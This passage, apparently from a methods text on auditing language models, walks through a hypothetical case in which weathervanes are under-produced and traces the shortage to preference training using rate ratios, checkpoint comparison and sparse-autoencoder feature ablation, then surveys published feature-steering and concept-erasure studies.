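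$$0.2 \times 2.5\% + 0.8 \times 0.2\% = 0.66\%$$

of its descriptions, or 330 of them. It mentioned them in 125, a ratio of 0.38. Most of the apparent tenfold shortage has now gone.

**Estimate the ratio.** The auditor noticed weathervanes because their count was low, so the test needs fresh data. The auditor draws 40,000 new descriptions from the training text, writes a prompt to match the setting of each, and samples one answer per prompt with neutral settings. Weathervanes appear in $x_R = 528$ of the training descriptions and $x_G = 201$ of the model's. For sets of equal size, an approximate 95 percent interval for the ratio is

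$$\frac{x_G}{x_R} \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/x_G + 1/x_R}}$$

which gives 0.38, with a range from 0.32 to 0.45. This rules out natural rarity, and context mismatch can no longer explain the shortage unless the prompts differ from the training text in some way the auditor overlooked. The auditor also counts 20 other architectural details that are about as common in the training text, such as cupolas and shutters. Their ratios lie between 0.84 and 1.12, so the model doesn't under-produce everything this rare.

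The auditor asks for a building with a weathervane in 40 wordings, ten times each. People judge 372 of the 400 descriptions correct, or 93 percent, compared with 94 percent for the comparable details. Every wording succeeds at least seven times out of ten. These results make weak learning very unlikely. If the requests had failed, the cause could have been weak learning, strong suppression, or poor captions or wording.

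The developer has also released the version from before the final round of training, in which the model learned from pairs of answers that people had ranked, so the two versions can be compared. Given the same 40,000 prompts, the earlier version mentions weathervanes in 510 descriptions of about the same length. This is 0.97 times the rate in the training text, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.09, so the shortage arose in the final round. In 1,200 of the ranked pairs, only one answer mentioned a weathervane. People preferred the other answer in 780 of these pairs, or 65 percent, compared with 51 percent for the comparable details. The final round contained no example answers to imitate, so the rankings are the likely cause.

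The auditor now looks for the mechanism, using an autoencoder with 16,384 features trained on the model's own activations. On half of the prompts, the auditor finds the five features whose removal most increases the probability of words for weathervanes. On 20,000 other prompts, removing one of the five raises the number of descriptions with weathervanes from 100 to 230. Removing any one of 20 random features, while changing the activations by the same amount, gives between 84 and 117. The comparable details change by less than 10 percent, and readers find that the new weathervanes fit the text. The rate ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.87, just below the reference. In the earlier version, removing the same feature raises the count from 255 to 262, a difference that chance could explain.

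This is about as strong a case for suppression as an outsider could make. It doesn't show that anyone intended to remove weathervanes. People might have ranked answers that mentioned them lower because they found the detail a cliché. If the search had found no such feature, the auditor could still report that the final round had cut the rate by about 60 percent, but not how.

### Published audits

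Most published studies take only some of these steps. Bohacek and colleagues matched contexts, requested two concepts and compared two versions of a model, but did not count the concepts in each generator's actual training data or intervene on the generators' internal activity.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went further with interventions, though they were studying something that models say too often. They asked three chat models open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?", along with practical requests such as recipes. They collected 4,000 answers each from the Qwen and Gemma models. They picked out vocabulary common in the introspective answers and rare in the practical ones, and ranked features by how much more active they were when that vocabulary appeared. They then steered the top features up and down, with random directions as controls. Suppressing the top feature reduced the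 vocabulary to between 9 and 40 percent of its usual rate, depending on the model. Their four-stage method does not compare the outputs with training data or an earlier version of the model, so it can identify a feature that drives a habit but cannot determine whether the habit is out of proportion to the data.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses sparse features to study image generators from which researchers have erased a concept. It selects features that were specific to the concept in the original model and compares their response in the edited one. It then amplifies these features in the edited model, at a strength chosen on separate data, and counts how often a detector finds the concept in the images. The main measure is this success rate minus that of a random control, so the concept's occasional reappearance under any disturbance doesn't count as recovery. The method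 needs the original model to establish the features' expected response, but an auditor of a released model often lacks it.
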